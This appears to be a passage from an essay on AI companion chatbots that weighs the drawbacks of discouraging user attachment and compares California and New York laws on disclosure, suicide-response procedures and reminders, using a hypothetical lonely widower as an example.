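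Discouraging attachment also has drawbacks. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes an instruction, apparently written for Claude, to take particular care not to let users become emotionally attached. The commenter objects that this is especially hard on people who have no other relationships. A companion that became distant whenever the widower grew fond of it could leave him lonelier than before, at least until he found other company.

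American lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing among these targets. California and New York both have laws that define companion chatbots by what they do rather than how companies market them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). California's law, signed in October 2025, covers systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies only to systems that remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions without prompting and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service bots.

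New York and California each have a law requiring companies to disclose that an AI companion isn't human, though California's applies this requirement only where a reasonable person could be misled. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companies to repeat the disclosure every three hours, and California requires them to send a reminder every three hours to take a break to users they know are minors. Neither law requires companies to find out whether their users are better off.

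The widower probably knows he is talking to a machine, and he stops after an hour, so he would never see the three-hourly reminder. New York's law might not even cover his companion if it listened well but asked about his feelings only when he raised them.
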